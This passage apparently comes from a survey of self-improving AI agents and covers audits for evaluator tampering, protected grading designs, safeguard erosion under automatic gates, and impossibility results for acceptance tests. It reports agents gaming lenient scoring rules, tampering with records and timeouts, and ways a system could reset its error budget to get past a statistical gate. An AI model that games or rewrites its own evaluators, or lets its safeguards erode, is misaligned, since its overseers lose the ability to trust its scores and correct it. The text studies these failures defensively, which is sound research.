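| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

The real audit used Luna because it was much cheaper than the two best models. Luna was less good at explaining what it found. It named the right role for 40.2 percent of the tampered edits and the right obligation for 46.0 percent, counting missed edits as wrong.

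The test may also overstate how well Luna detects tampering, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family, wrote the inserted edits. Sol wrote the benign edits too, so Luna couldn't succeed just by recognizing Sol's style, and Sol's instructions were based on real cases the researchers found by hand. But tampering by other models may look different.

### What Luna flagged

The real audit covered AFlow, Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine, ADAS (the project that produced Meta Agent Search) and ScientistOne. ScientistOne doesn't rewrite its own harness, but its agents edit task files and shared settings.

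| System | Turns with a flagged edit | Flagged edits per turn | Flagged edits in the final best agent | Benign edits per turn that would give the same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | unknown | 29 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 | 20 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 | 15 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 | 5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 | 3 |

The last column can be used to check the others. The false-alarm rate of 6.3 percent applies to each edit, and one turn can contain many edits. If a turn contains ten benign edits and Luna's errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag is $1-0.937^{10}$, or 48 percent. With 20 benign edits per turn, false alarms alone would produce a share like the one for Hyperagents.

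Real changes often contain many edits across several files, so false alarms could account for a good part of these results. They could also explain some of the difference between systems, because larger changes give the auditor more chances to be wrong.

On the other hand, the benign edits in the test were deliberately similar to tampering, so Luna may make fewer mistakes on ordinary code. It also missed a quarter of the tampered edits. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's findings from outside the test by hand, but the main paper doesn't report how many were correct. The percentages are best read as the share of turns that need checking, not as rates of tampering.

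In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some flagged edits from the first ten turns were still present in the final best agent after 80 to 100 turns. This doesn't mean that selection favored them. At the average rate for Hyperagents, a line of five or six ancestors would collect 5.2 flagged edits even if the edits had no effect on selection, as long as no later edit removed them.

### Internal records and official scores

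None of this shows that the published scores were false. In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, people controlled the official evaluator and kept it outside the code that the agents could edit. An agent could rewrite how it judged its own work, but the score that determined its chance of becoming a parent came from the official evaluator.

About 59 percent of the flagged edits in Hyperagents affected evaluation, but this is less serious than it sounds because Wang and colleagues classify code by what it does, not by which part of the system runs it. If an agent tries a task three times and scores its attempts to choose which one to submit, the scoring code counts as evaluation. A scoring script in the agent's workspace would also count, even if the outer loop used its own separate copy.

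A corrupted internal record can do harm even if it doesn't inflate any official score. One meta agent in Hyperagents planned later edits from its notes on which earlier generations were most accurate, and a false entry could have misdirected the search for many turns. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30 percent of the flagged edits affected recording, the largest share of any role. Such records become more dangerous when an official evaluator relies on them, as in the experiment with the markers.

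Removing the flagged edits from the final agents and rerunning the official tests would settle how much the edits mattered, but the audit didn't do this. If the scores stayed the same, most of the edits would be poor bookkeeping. If the scores fell, the edits might have exploited the evaluator, or they might have been useful changes that Luna wrongly flagged.

### Keeping the grader outside

An auditor that misses a quarter of the tampered edits is a weak defense by itself. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping grading scripts, tests and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, so that the agent can't change them. It also recommends preventing an edited agent from giving itself wider access to files, networks or other programs than its parent had.

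Preventing agents from changing the evaluator may not be enough if they can still read it. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that several systems, including EvoX, direct their components to read the evaluator's source code. A search with access to the test cases may produce programs that fit those cases but do worse on new ones.

Ai and colleagues' own system, EvoTrias, gives a coding agent full freedom to write the next program but doesn't let it choose which earlier programs to build on or judge the result. A small program checks each tool call before it runs and refuses any attempt to read the evaluator's files. Ai and colleagues report that this freedom helps the agent write programs, but inflates the score if it extends to judging them.

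Deciding what to protect is harder with robots. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that moves its camera so it no longer shows an object slipping from the robot's grip. The code that checks for success is intact, but its input is misleading. The survey recommends judging changes by evidence that the system can't rewrite, such as separate instruments, protected raw measurements or human review.

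It also describes a simulated experiment, SEAR, in which one agent wrote and saved its own success checker. The checker marked 699 attempts as successful and was wrong about 91 percent of them. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6 percent, while two similar runs without the checker reached 15.5 and 23.6 percent. A bad evaluator that an agent writes for itself can ruin what it learns even if the agent isn't trying to cheat.

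### The Infinity Machine

Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent built around this separation. It looks for better solutions to open problems in fields such as quantum information and chip design, and it can also propose changes to itself. It has two parts:

- The *genome* contains what the system may change: its prompts, tools and skills, a playbook of lessons from earlier runs, and the instructions for the meta agent.
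- The *kernel* contains what it may not change, including the scoring programs, hidden test data, archive, budget and acceptance gate.

Anything that would let the agent change its own grade belongs in the kernel. The kernel also keeps its own record of tool calls and tests every solution in a fresh sandbox, so it doesn't rely on the agent's account of what ran. That would have prevented the trick with the markers.

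A proposed change to the genome has to pass several checks:

1. It can alter at most 12 files, all of them in the genome. The kernel rejects the change before any testing if even one byte of a kernel file is different.
2. The kernel tests the new version on two sets of tasks, one of them withheld from the agent. Neither score may fall by more than 0.03, an allowance for noise.
3. The new version may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current one.
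4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the change waits for a person to review it.

The last check flags very large gains. It would have caught the timeout edit that raised agent Z's score from 0.20 to 0.60, but not an edit that raised a score by 0.1. Under the second check, small losses on the withheld tasks could add up over successive versions, because the gate compares each new version with the current one and not with the original.

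Only one change that the system derived from its own experience has reached this gate. After 16 runs, the system wrote four lessons for its playbook, including one to list the approaches earlier runs tried and choose a new one. With these lessons, the score on the first set of tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and stayed at 1.000 on the withheld set. But the cost rose from $2.72 to $5.50, or 2.02 times as much, so the gate rejected the change. The gain was also smaller than the allowance for noise.

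All the system's discoveries, including four results in quantum information that went beyond the published state of the art, therefore came from the genome it started with. Ganesan made several of the most important changes to the system by hand. The kernel protected the grades in these runs, but the gate has never been tested against a tampering attempt, so how well it would stop one is unknown.

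### Evaluators that the system writes

Normally, an evaluator that the system proposes does nothing until a person approves it. The Infinity Machine also has an autonomous mode, in which agents choose a problem and write the program that scores solutions to it. Three checks replace the human approval:

1. The kernel runs the new scoring program on examples with known answers, including some that it should reject.
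2. A second agent tries to build invalid solutions that the program will accept, and the kernel tests each of them.
3. After the search, an agent that has never seen the scoring program writes its own checker and applies it to the best solution.

Ganesan ran this mode three times. In the first run, the second agent noticed that the record to beat was out of date. The system had planned to improve on a code with 215 words, but someone had already published one with 223. Without this check, the system could have found the published code again and announced it as a discovery. The scoring programs the system then used also rejected every invalid solution, about 20 in each run.

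In the second run, however, all three checks missed a serious mistake. The task was to find a smaller sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of 31 numbers in order. The record was 180 comparisons. The agent that set up the task entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so larger networks got higher scores:

| Comparisons | Intended score | Actual score |
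|---|---|---|
| 186 (an older network) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 179 (a new record) | 0.64 | 0.36 |

If the search had found a network with 179 comparisons, the system would have treated it as worse and left it out of the final report. The checks tested whether the program accepted valid networks, but not whether it gave better networks higher scores. Ganesan had made the same mistake on a chip-design task and caught it before the search began. All three autonomous runs tied existing records, so the reversed score did no damage.

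Evaluators written by people had faults too. Ganesan counts four cases in which agents exploited scoring rules that were too lenient. One task asked for the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers, measured by its number of adjustable parameters. An agent reduced the count from five to one by writing the other four values into the program as constants. In another task, agents searched telescope data for planets passing in front of stars. The rules gave credit for one-off dips in brightness, and one agent submitted 240 of them.

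These agents gamed the evaluator without tampering with it. Moser and colleagues would expect this from a proposer that can anticipate its gate, and locking the evaluator doesn't prevent it. Of the 39 runs in the main experiments that beat their parent's score, eight owed some or all of the gain to a scoring program that Ganesan later had to fix.

Ganesan concludes in the safety discussion that the main remaining risk was the harness rather than the agent. The hidden tests were only as reliable as the scoring programs Ganesan had written, and agents could exploit two of those programs for a full round before they were repaired. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the loophole in their notes or messages before Ganesan found it in the scores, so reading their notes was a useful check that took little effort.

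### Safeguards that a score doesn't measure

Selection can keep an unsafe agent even if nobody tampers with the evaluator or games it. This happened in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, when Zhang and colleagues changed the permission rules but left old scores in the archive. Those runs used the Darwin Gödel Machine's original code for choosing parents and updating the archive. When the researchers rescored the archived programs under the new rules, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed the main tests, but three of those programs still took unauthorized actions in a separate set of tests.

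In a related experiment with 72 runs, rechecking only the programs chosen as parents still left 22 unsafe programs in use at the end, while rechecking each program before putting it into use left none that failed the main tests.

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studies a problem that fresh scores don't solve. An agent's instructions often contain several safeguards against the same harm. While one of them works, deleting another has almost no visible effect, so a gate that checks only results may let the safeguards disappear one by one.

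In the main experiment, an assistant had notes containing login details for several apps, and in some tasks a note held another person's password. The starting instructions had four safeguards. The first labeled each note with its owner's name, the second told the assistant to compare a noted password with the user's own before using it, the third told it to check the account after logging in, and the fourth was a general rule against using other people's passwords. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of the first two was enough to prevent nearly all misuse.

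So and colleagues measure this protection by its *margin*, the smallest number of safeguards whose loss would make the agent unsafe. If $T$ is the current set of safeguards and $h(T')$ is the rate of harm with only the set $T'$ in place, the margin is

$$m(T) = \min\{\,|T \setminus T'| : T' \subseteq T,\; h(T') > 0.05\,\}$$

The margin started at 2 because misuse stayed rare until both the owner labels and the password comparison were removed. Deleting only the owner labels would lower the margin to 1 but barely change the assistant's behavior. The researchers call this kind of deletion *masked*.

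The gates compared the old and new instructions on 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap. By definition, a masked deletion leaves the rate of harm at 5 percent or less, so four traps have at most a 19 percent chance ($1-0.95^4$) of revealing any new harm. The measured rate of new harm was 1.6 percent, which lowers that chance to about 6 percent.

The researchers ran 411 loops with ten gate rules in two environments. Most were stress tests, in which each of up to eight turns proposed deleting a randomly chosen safeguard. These are the results for five of the rules in the password environment, with six loops each:

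| Gate | Accepts a change if | Loops that became unsafe | Average final margin | Misuse with a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | the agent solves more tasks | 5 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Veto | it also causes no new harm on the batch's traps | 1 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Audit veto | it solves more tasks and stays safe in 120 extra runs | 0 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Margin-aware | it solves more tasks and would stay safe after losing any one safeguard | 0 | 1.33 | 4% |
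| Paired | the gain in solved tasks is statistically significant | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

In this environment the safeguards had little effect on how many tasks the assistant solved, so the greedy gate's decisions depended mostly on chance. It accepted 48 percent of the proposed deletions, compared with 4 percent for the paired gate. But the paired gate also rejected most small improvements. It accepted a change that actually raised the success rate by 7.5 points only 8 percent of the time.

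The audit veto shows the problem most clearly. All six of its loops ended with an assistant whose behavior appeared safe. But when the researchers gave the final instructions to Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, it misused passwords in 21 percent of its attempts at the trap tasks. Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the owner labels, which DeepSeek did not need. The lost safeguards made little difference with two stronger models, so the problem matters most when someone moves an agent's instructions to a cheaper model without retesting them.

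### When safeguards are expensive

A significance test protects safeguards only if deleting them doesn't help. In the second environment, an agent had to delete old files without removing any still in use. With only three steps allowed per task, the safeguards left too few for the work. The agent solved 30 percent of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards in place and 100 percent with none. Deleting a safeguard therefore counted as a real improvement by the gate's standard, and 7 of 12 loops with the paired gate became unsafe.

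More testing made the loops less safe. One safeguard told the agent to ask a file's owner before deleting it, and the researchers adjusted how often the owner failed to reply so that the safeguard lowered the agent's success rate by 15 points. The paired gate kept all six loops safe with batches of 20 tasks, but all six became unsafe with batches of 40.

This is because a new version that solves every task the old one did needs at least five extra successes to pass. The chance of five coin flips all coming up heads is 3 percent, while for four it is 6 percent. Deleting a safeguard that lowers the score by 15 points gains about three tasks in a batch of 20 and about six in a batch of 40. The larger batch measures the benefit of the deletion more accurately, but the gate still doesn't account for the lost protection.

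The stress tests show how gates respond to deletions, but not how often real systems propose them. So and colleagues also ran GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, three times unmodified. GEPA kept all the password rules word for word, but in two of the three runs it rewrote the notes template to tell the assistant to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still followed the rules. The weaker model misused passwords in 2 of 40 attempts at the trap tasks with one rewritten template and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 under the original instructions.

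One remedy, the margin-aware gate, tests what would happen if each remaining safeguard failed. It kept every loop safe in both environments, but in the file-deletion environment it did so by keeping three safeguards that lowered success by 35 points. The gate checks only whether safeguards work, not how they are worded, and it let a language model weaken the password comparison in all three loops where the model could rewrite the text freely.

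The other remedy was to freeze the text of the safeguards, much as Lenat protected part of Eurisko's code. In the file-deletion environment, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops safe and lowered success by only 5 points. In the password environment, four loops with frozen safeguards solved more ordinary tasks than the loops that could rewrite freely, and the weaker model misused passwords in only 1.9 percent of its attempts at the trap tasks. But someone has to decide in advance which text matters for safety. In one of those four loops, the model left the frozen safeguards alone but added a tip elsewhere in the instructions advising against extra account checks.

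## What an automatic acceptance test can guarantee

In the password and file-deletion experiments, some gates accepted harmful changes, and the strictest one rejected most small improvements. More testing can often reduce both kinds of mistake, but Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate can avoid both for every possible change.

A gate is *sound* if it never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, and *complete* if it never rejects one that is. If $V(a,a')$ is the gate's verdict on replacing agent $a$ with $a'$, and $J$ is the true score, the two properties are:

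$$\text{Sound: } V(a,a')=1 \Rightarrow J(a')>J(a) \qquad \text{Complete: } J(a')>J(a) \Rightarrow V(a,a')=1$$

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

### A program that makes every verdict wrong

The proof uses a simple true score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. The gate can be any program that always finishes.

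Suppose someone has written a sound and complete gate. The current agent, $a$, is a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. The proposed replacement, $a'$, works like this:

1. It runs a copy of the gate on the change from $a$ to $a'$.
2. If the gate accepts the change, $a'$ outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects the change, $a'$ outputs 1.

| Verdict | Output of $a'$ | Is $a'$ an improvement? | Property the gate lacks |
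|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | No | Soundness |
| Reject | 1 | Yes | Completeness |

The gate is wrong either way, so no sound and complete gate can exist. The gate always gives the same verdict on the same pair of programs, so $a'$ always outputs the same number, and that number makes the verdict wrong. The result therefore doesn't depend on $a'$ changing its behavior after the decision.

In the first step, $a'$ has to pass its own code to the gate. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that programs that can use their own code in this way exist. A simple example is a program that prints its own source code.

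The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, such as its success rate on a benchmark, provided some programs score higher than others. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a similar limit from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about which properties of programs a computer can determine. Moser and colleagues' version also produces a specific program that defeats the gate, and they use it to rule out the easier task of finding one improvement in a list of proposals instead of judging every change. The list could contain a program like $a'$ and otherwise only copies of $a$. If the system picks $a'$, $a'$ outputs 0 and is no improvement. If it doesn't, $a'$ outputs 1 and the system has missed the only improvement on the list.

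These are worst-case results. Every gate is wrong about some change, but it may be right about every change a particular system proposes. Moser and colleagues say that self-improvement can still occur and that people can build useful gates for restricted settings.

### Randomness, secrecy and memory

A random gate has the same limit. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time. A second program could run the gate on every possible sequence of coin flips, calculate the probability of acceptance, and accept if that probability is at least one half. This program would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which the first proof rules out.

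Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for a proposer to write $a'$, but $a'$ still exists, so the gate still isn't both sound and complete. Secrecy also protects less as the proposer learns which changes the gate accepts. Later versions of an agent usually have some of this information, because they are built from accepted changes.

For every state of its memory, there is a change that an acceptance test with memory gets wrong, because in any one state it behaves like a test without memory. It might give a different result for the same change later, when its memory is in another state.

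The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person. This leaves room for human judgment to help, but doesn't show that it does.

### The improvements that proofs miss

If its axioms are true, a proof-based gate like the Gödel machine's never accepts a bad change, but it is incomplete because it fails to accept infinitely many good ones. Suppose the current agent runs forever without producing an output. Its score is 0, so any program that outputs 1 would be an improvement. Before accepting such a program, the gate needs a proof that the current agent will never output 1. Running the agent for any length of time can't prove this, and for some programs no proof exists.

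A computer could work through all possible proofs and list every change that a proof-based gate would accept, but no program can list all the true improvements. If the gate missed only finitely many of them, a programmer could complete the list by adding those by hand, so the gate must miss infinitely many.

### Guarantees for limited tests

Limits on time and on the number of proposals avoid the contradiction. Suppose an agent succeeds only if it outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and the gate tests at most $B$ proposals, with a time limit for generating each one. The gate can then run every proposal for $T$ steps and return the first that beats the current agent. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure always finishes, returns only programs that improve on the current agent's time-limited score, and finds such a program if the proposals include one.

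The self-referential program fails here because it can't run the gate in time. If $T$ is 1,000 steps and there are 20 proposals, the gate may need more than 20,000 steps, so a proposal that runs the gate inside itself will time out and score 0.

However, a sound and complete gate for the time-limited score can still make an agent worse. Moser and colleagues construct a series of agents that each attempt the same six tasks. "Fast" means a correct answer within the time limit, and "slow" means a correct answer after it:

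| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 6 |
| First change | fast | slow | slow | slow | slow | wrong | 1 | 5 |
| Second change | fast | fast | slow | slow | wrong | wrong | 2 | 4 |
| Third change | fast | fast | fast | wrong | wrong | wrong | 3 | 3 |

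Each change makes one slow answer fast and another slow answer wrong. The measured score counts only fast answers, so it rises from 0 to 3 while the true score falls from 6 to 3. The gate applies its rule correctly and accepts every change. Nobody has tampered with the test, and none of the agents refers to the gate.

Counting timeouts as failures hides correct answers here, just as counting them as passes could hide failures in the earlier example with agent Z. A longer time limit would reveal the problem, so Moser and colleagues recommend using a short limit for routine tests and occasionally retesting with a longer one. It is an open question how fast an agent could get worse if it adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

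### An error budget for the whole run

These guarantees also assume that the gate can measure the time-limited score exactly. In practice scores are noisy, so a useless change will sometimes score higher by luck.

The usual remedy is a significance test, as in the paired gate from the password experiment. *Statistical Gödel Machines*, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025 and later revised, compares the current agent and the new one on the same examples. It counts a win when only the new agent gets an example right, and a loss when only the current agent does. If the change made no difference, wins and losses would be equally likely. The probability of eight wins and no losses would then be 0.4 percent, while the probability of five or more wins out of eight would be 36 percent.

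The usual 5 percent threshold keeps the risk of accepting a useless change low for a single test, but not over a long run. If each useless change has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 40 will pass is $1-0.95^{40}$, or about 87 percent.

Wu and colleagues instead divide one error budget, $\delta$, among all the tests in a run. The $k$th test may accept a useless or harmful change with a probability of at most

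$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

If $\delta$ is 5 percent, the first test gets 2.5 percent, the second 0.83 percent and the third 0.42 percent. These shares never add up to more than 5 percent, however many tests there are, so the probability of accepting even one such change during the run is also at most 5 percent. This holds even if the tests aren't independent.

| Useless changes tested | Chance of accepting at least one, with 5% for every test | Maximum chance with a 5% budget | Share for the last test |
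|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 4.5% | 0.045% |
| 40 | 87% | 4.9% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 4.95% | 0.0005% |

The gate can also check the results as they arrive, with a series of imaginary bets. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a simple version. The gate starts with $1 and bets half its money that the next result will be a win, so each win multiplies the money by 1.5 and each loss halves it. If the change is useless, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The gate can therefore accept the change as soon as it has $20. Eight straight wins are enough, since $1.5^8$ is 25.6, but a single loss raises the requirement to ten wins.

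### What the extra caution cost

In the revised paper's first experiment, a program estimated integrals and could change how finely it divided the interval. When a quick screening test alone decided which changes to keep, 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs accepted at least one harmful change. With the error budget, no run did, and the final share of integrals solved rose from 75.8 to 77.7 percent, but the process needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons. A gate that allowed a 5 percent chance of error on every test also accepted no harmful changes, and it needed slightly fewer comparisons than the budget. The experiment therefore shows the value of a second, more careful test, but not of the budget.

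A simulation with 40 proposed changes per run compared those two gates more directly. The researchers knew the true effect of every change. In one version the largest possible gain was 0.25, and in another it was 0.10:

| | Gains up to 0.25, 5% per test | Gains up to 0.25, error budget | Gains up to 0.10, 5% per test | Gains up to 0.10, error budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that accepted a useless or harmful change | 3.95% | 0.15% | 3.95% | 0.15% |
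| Useful changes accepted per run | 5.36 | 5.03 | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| Comparisons per run | 5,960 | 7,135 | 6,524 | 6,737 |
| Final utility | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The gate with a 5 percent limit per test did much better than the 87 percent calculation suggests. A quick screening first removed most useless changes, so in a typical run only about four changes with no effect reached the full test. The full test also accepted those changes less often than its 5 percent limit allowed.

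The budget made mistakes even rarer, but nearly all the mistakes it prevented were harmless changes that had no effect. When gains were small, the budget also made the system miss about three quarters of its useful changes. It would be more useful where one bad change could do serious, lasting damage.

Wu and colleagues also used the gate while training an image classifier. The first proposed change, a lower learning rate, had 3,941 wins and 954 losses. The gate accepted it, and accuracy on a separate set of images rose from 65.4 to 77.4 percent. The second change had looked slightly better in development but had 401 wins and 405 losses, so the gate rejected it. The procedure can therefore run on a real learning system, but two decisions are too few to measure how often it makes mistakes. The original paper also reported a certified gain of 5.5 percentage points on CIFAR-100, another set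 of images. The revised paper no longer describes this gain as certified, and the average gain in a matched comparison was 1.5 points.

Experiments with language-model agents give stronger evidence that some statistical test is better than none. ZayxShawn let small Qwen2.5 models revise their own prompts when no real improvement was available. A gate that kept every change that raised the score accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100 percent of them did not improve accuracy on a larger test. Under this gate, the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. The betting gate accepted fewer than one change per run, and accuracy stayed about the same.

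A higher average can also hide damage to particular tasks. If an edit fixes six tasks and breaks five, the average still rises. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured this in agents that edit their own written instructions. With a gate that checked only the average, accepted edits broke up to 45.6 percent of the tasks already solved. Their gate counts wins and losses and limits how many solved tasks an edit may break. It lowered this share in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the final scores were 8.7 points higher on average. Neither SAGE nor PACE limits the chance of a mistake over a whole run.

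### When a gate stops accepting changes

As an error budget shrinks, useful changes are less likely to pass. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, a change with a gain of 0.10 had a 29 percent chance of passing the full test at the 5 percent level, but under 5 percent if it was the tenth change to reach that test under the budget. They prove that if every test in this simulation has the same maximum number of comparisons, the system will accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever.

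Larger tests can help offset the shrinking budget. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that Wu and colleagues use for some tests, confirming a gain of the same size takes about 2.8 times as many examples on the 40th test as on the first, and about 4.6 times as many on the thousandth. But a gain half as large takes four times as many examples on any test, so shrinking gains may be a bigger obstacle than the shrinking budget.

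A different gate has a ceiling on the performance it can certify. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, analyze a gate that requires enough improvement on failed tasks to outweigh possible losses on solved ones. If $Z$ is the current failure rate, $\delta$ is now the average change that the gate allows on solved tasks, and $\varepsilon$ is the total measurement error, the gate can certify further progress only while

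$$J(a) < 1-(1-Z)\delta-\varepsilon$$

Suppose an agent solves 90 percent of its tasks, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.06. The ceiling is $1-0.90\times0.05-0.06$, or 0.895, which the agent already exceeds. The gate would reject even a change that fixed every remaining failure and broke nothing, because its calculation uses the largest allowed loss instead of the actual one. Cai and colleagues show that a gate that measures each change's actual losses can accept improvements beyond this ceiling. They also prove that the minimum gains certified for successive changes add up if the chance of error is limited over the whole run and the tasks and scoring stay the same.

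### If the system can rewrite its gate

A system that rewrites its gate may well improve it, for instance by adding tests for failures the old gate missed. But if the new gate is also a program that always finishes, the theorem still applies, and there is some change it would misjudge. The same is true of a second automatic gate that decides on changes to the first.

A system can also break a statistical guarantee without changing the test. Suppose it edits its test counter so that the count resets to 1 for each test. Every change then gets the 2.5 percent error budget meant for the first test. Over 40 useless changes, the chance of accepting at least one could rise from under 5 percent to 64 percent, although each test is still valid. Wu and colleagues warn that restarting the error budget does not preserve the original guarantee.

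The guarantee also covers only the objective the test measures. If the evaluator counts timeouts as passes, the test may certify an agent as improved when it only times out more often. Wu and colleagues write that an error budget can't repair a badly chosen objective, contaminated test data or a changed evaluator.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built a system with a version of this gate and considered what happens when an agent produces its own data and evaluator. The published guarantees assume that both come from outside the agent. When they don't, the guarantees may still hold, but the theorems no longer prove them. Sengupta omitted the statistical gate for changes to the agent's code from the live coding runs because it took too long.

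Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, add a condition on what a system may change. They measure capacity as the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can fit however the examples are labelled. For example, a classifier that separates points on a line with a polynomial of degree $d$ can fit any labels on $d+1$ points. A system that keeps raising the degree can fit more of its data perfectly without learning anything that applies to new cases.

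Learning from enough examples is guaranteed to work, whatever the data, only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of everything the system could turn itself into. An acceptance test based on this result accepts a change only if it improves the validation score by a set margin and keeps the system within a limited-capacity family of models chosen before anyone looks at the validation data. Large neural networks often work well without such a limit, so a system that exceeds it loses the guarantee but won't necessarily fail. No one has yet found a usable measure of capacity for an agent that can change many parts of itself at once.

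The guarantee also holds only if the gate stays fixed or every change to it preserves the same limit on capacity. Otherwise, a system selected for short-term gains could loosen the limit whenever that raised its score. A second gate could protect the first, but it would need protection too. The three researchers do not claim to have solved this problem.

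## Whether control of the selection rules amounts to autonomy

Because an acceptance gate needs protection, and so does whatever protects it, people have to write at least one rule for the system to start with. A system that can edit its rules might still be autonomous, in the sense that it, rather than its designers, decides which changes last. That depends on what it can edit and on what determines whether an edit stays.

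| System | What it could edit | What judged an edit | What stayed human-written | Gain measured on separate tests? | Tampering seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Heuristics, records of their worth, control loop | Worth, plus Lenat's review | Tasks; later a small protected core | Not for the heuristics | False credit by H59 |
| Success-story algorithm | Its policy, including how it learned | Reward rate after the edit | Reward, instructions, comparison of rates | No | None reported |
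| Gödel machine (never built) | All its software | A proof using its current utility function | First axioms and utility function, until a proof justifies replacing them | No | Possible in theory |
| Gödel Agent | All its running code | A language model that had read the score | Tasks, answers, goal prompt | Yes | None reported, no check described |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent code | Benchmark tests | Parent selection, archive rule, evaluator | Partly | Removed markers; edits flagged in an audit |
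| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent; parent selection in one experiment | Benchmark tests; a language model for selection rules | Evaluator, tasks, archive rule | Yes | Edits flagged in an audit |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agents and their evaluators | Tests or a frozen evaluator for agents; an anchor for evaluators | Anchors, replacement rule | Yes for code; AI judges only for papers and proofs | None reported |
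| AIDE² | Research agent, including how it chose among its own solutions | A private grade | Outer loop | Yes | None reported |
| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, skills, lessons | Locked scoring programs | Scoring programs, acceptance gate | No edit passed the gate | Loopholes exploited, no tampering |

The flagged edits come from the audit by Wang and colleagues and include an unknown number of false alarms. In nearly every row, people wrote the standard for the final results. The main exception is the Infinity Machine's autonomous mode, in which an agent once entered a scoring range backwards.

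### Fixed rules as a limit

*Recursive self-improvement* usually means that a system gets better at improving itself, not only at its tasks. By that standard, some researchers regard a system with fixed outer rules as incomplete. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) reserves the term *recursive development* for systems that modify the procedures for generating, evaluating or admitting later changes. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that an agent should assess its own abilities, plan what to learn next and evaluate how well it learned. In the agents they examined, fixed loops designed by people handled most of these functions, which they argue limits how far the agents can adapt.

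The Darwin Gödel Machine supports the view that control of the selection rules matters to autonomy. Its rule for choosing parents poorly predicted which agents would have good descendants, but no agent could edit the rule, so people had to correct it. Zhang and colleagues, who built Hyperagents, count control of both parent selection and evaluation as part of full self-reference.

Other definitions don't require this. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, ask whether a system revises, and then reuses, the procedure that changes how it learns. They describe three versions of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches:

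- The first adds an instruction to run tests before submitting. This changes how the agent works.
- The second changes the rule that picks examples for its next round of training. This changes how it learns.
- The third replaces the procedure that writes such rules. It now searches over several candidate rules, where it used to adjust a single one.

Only the third version is recursive, yet its goal, acceptance criteria and budget stay fixed throughout.

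Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, use the term *improvement autonomy* for a robot's ability to improve without people driving the process. Their definition includes an outside evaluator, and the robot can't read, train on or modify the tests that determine whether it has improved. On this definition, a fixed standard is a condition for showing recursive improvement and doesn't count against it. Liu and van der Schaar also leave room for human control, since they treat how to divide responsibilities between people and agents as an open problem.

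### Higher scores from a different test

If a system changes its evaluator and its score then rises, the whole increase may come from the new evaluator. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which agents wrote their own tests. Those tests could keep giving favorable results while performance on sealed tests got worse. Using outside tests to choose which changes to keep reduced the damage.

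Researchers with this concern can accept that such a system acts without its designers' approval, but they doubt that its scores show any improvement. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that every kind of self-improvement it covers depends on a reliable signal of what counts as better, whether from a test, a proof checker or an AI judge.

Published studies often leave room for doubt even when the evaluator is fixed. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reviewed 90 studies of self-improvement. In 54 of them, the final evaluation was independent of selection. Another 14 used the evaluation tasks for selection as well, for instance to pick the best version, and 9 reported no evaluation beyond the tasks used in development. Sixty-six of the 90 described a single run of the loop or didn't specify the number of runs. Only 6 checked the system during the run,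 repeated the whole loop with an audit, and included an equal-budget comparison.

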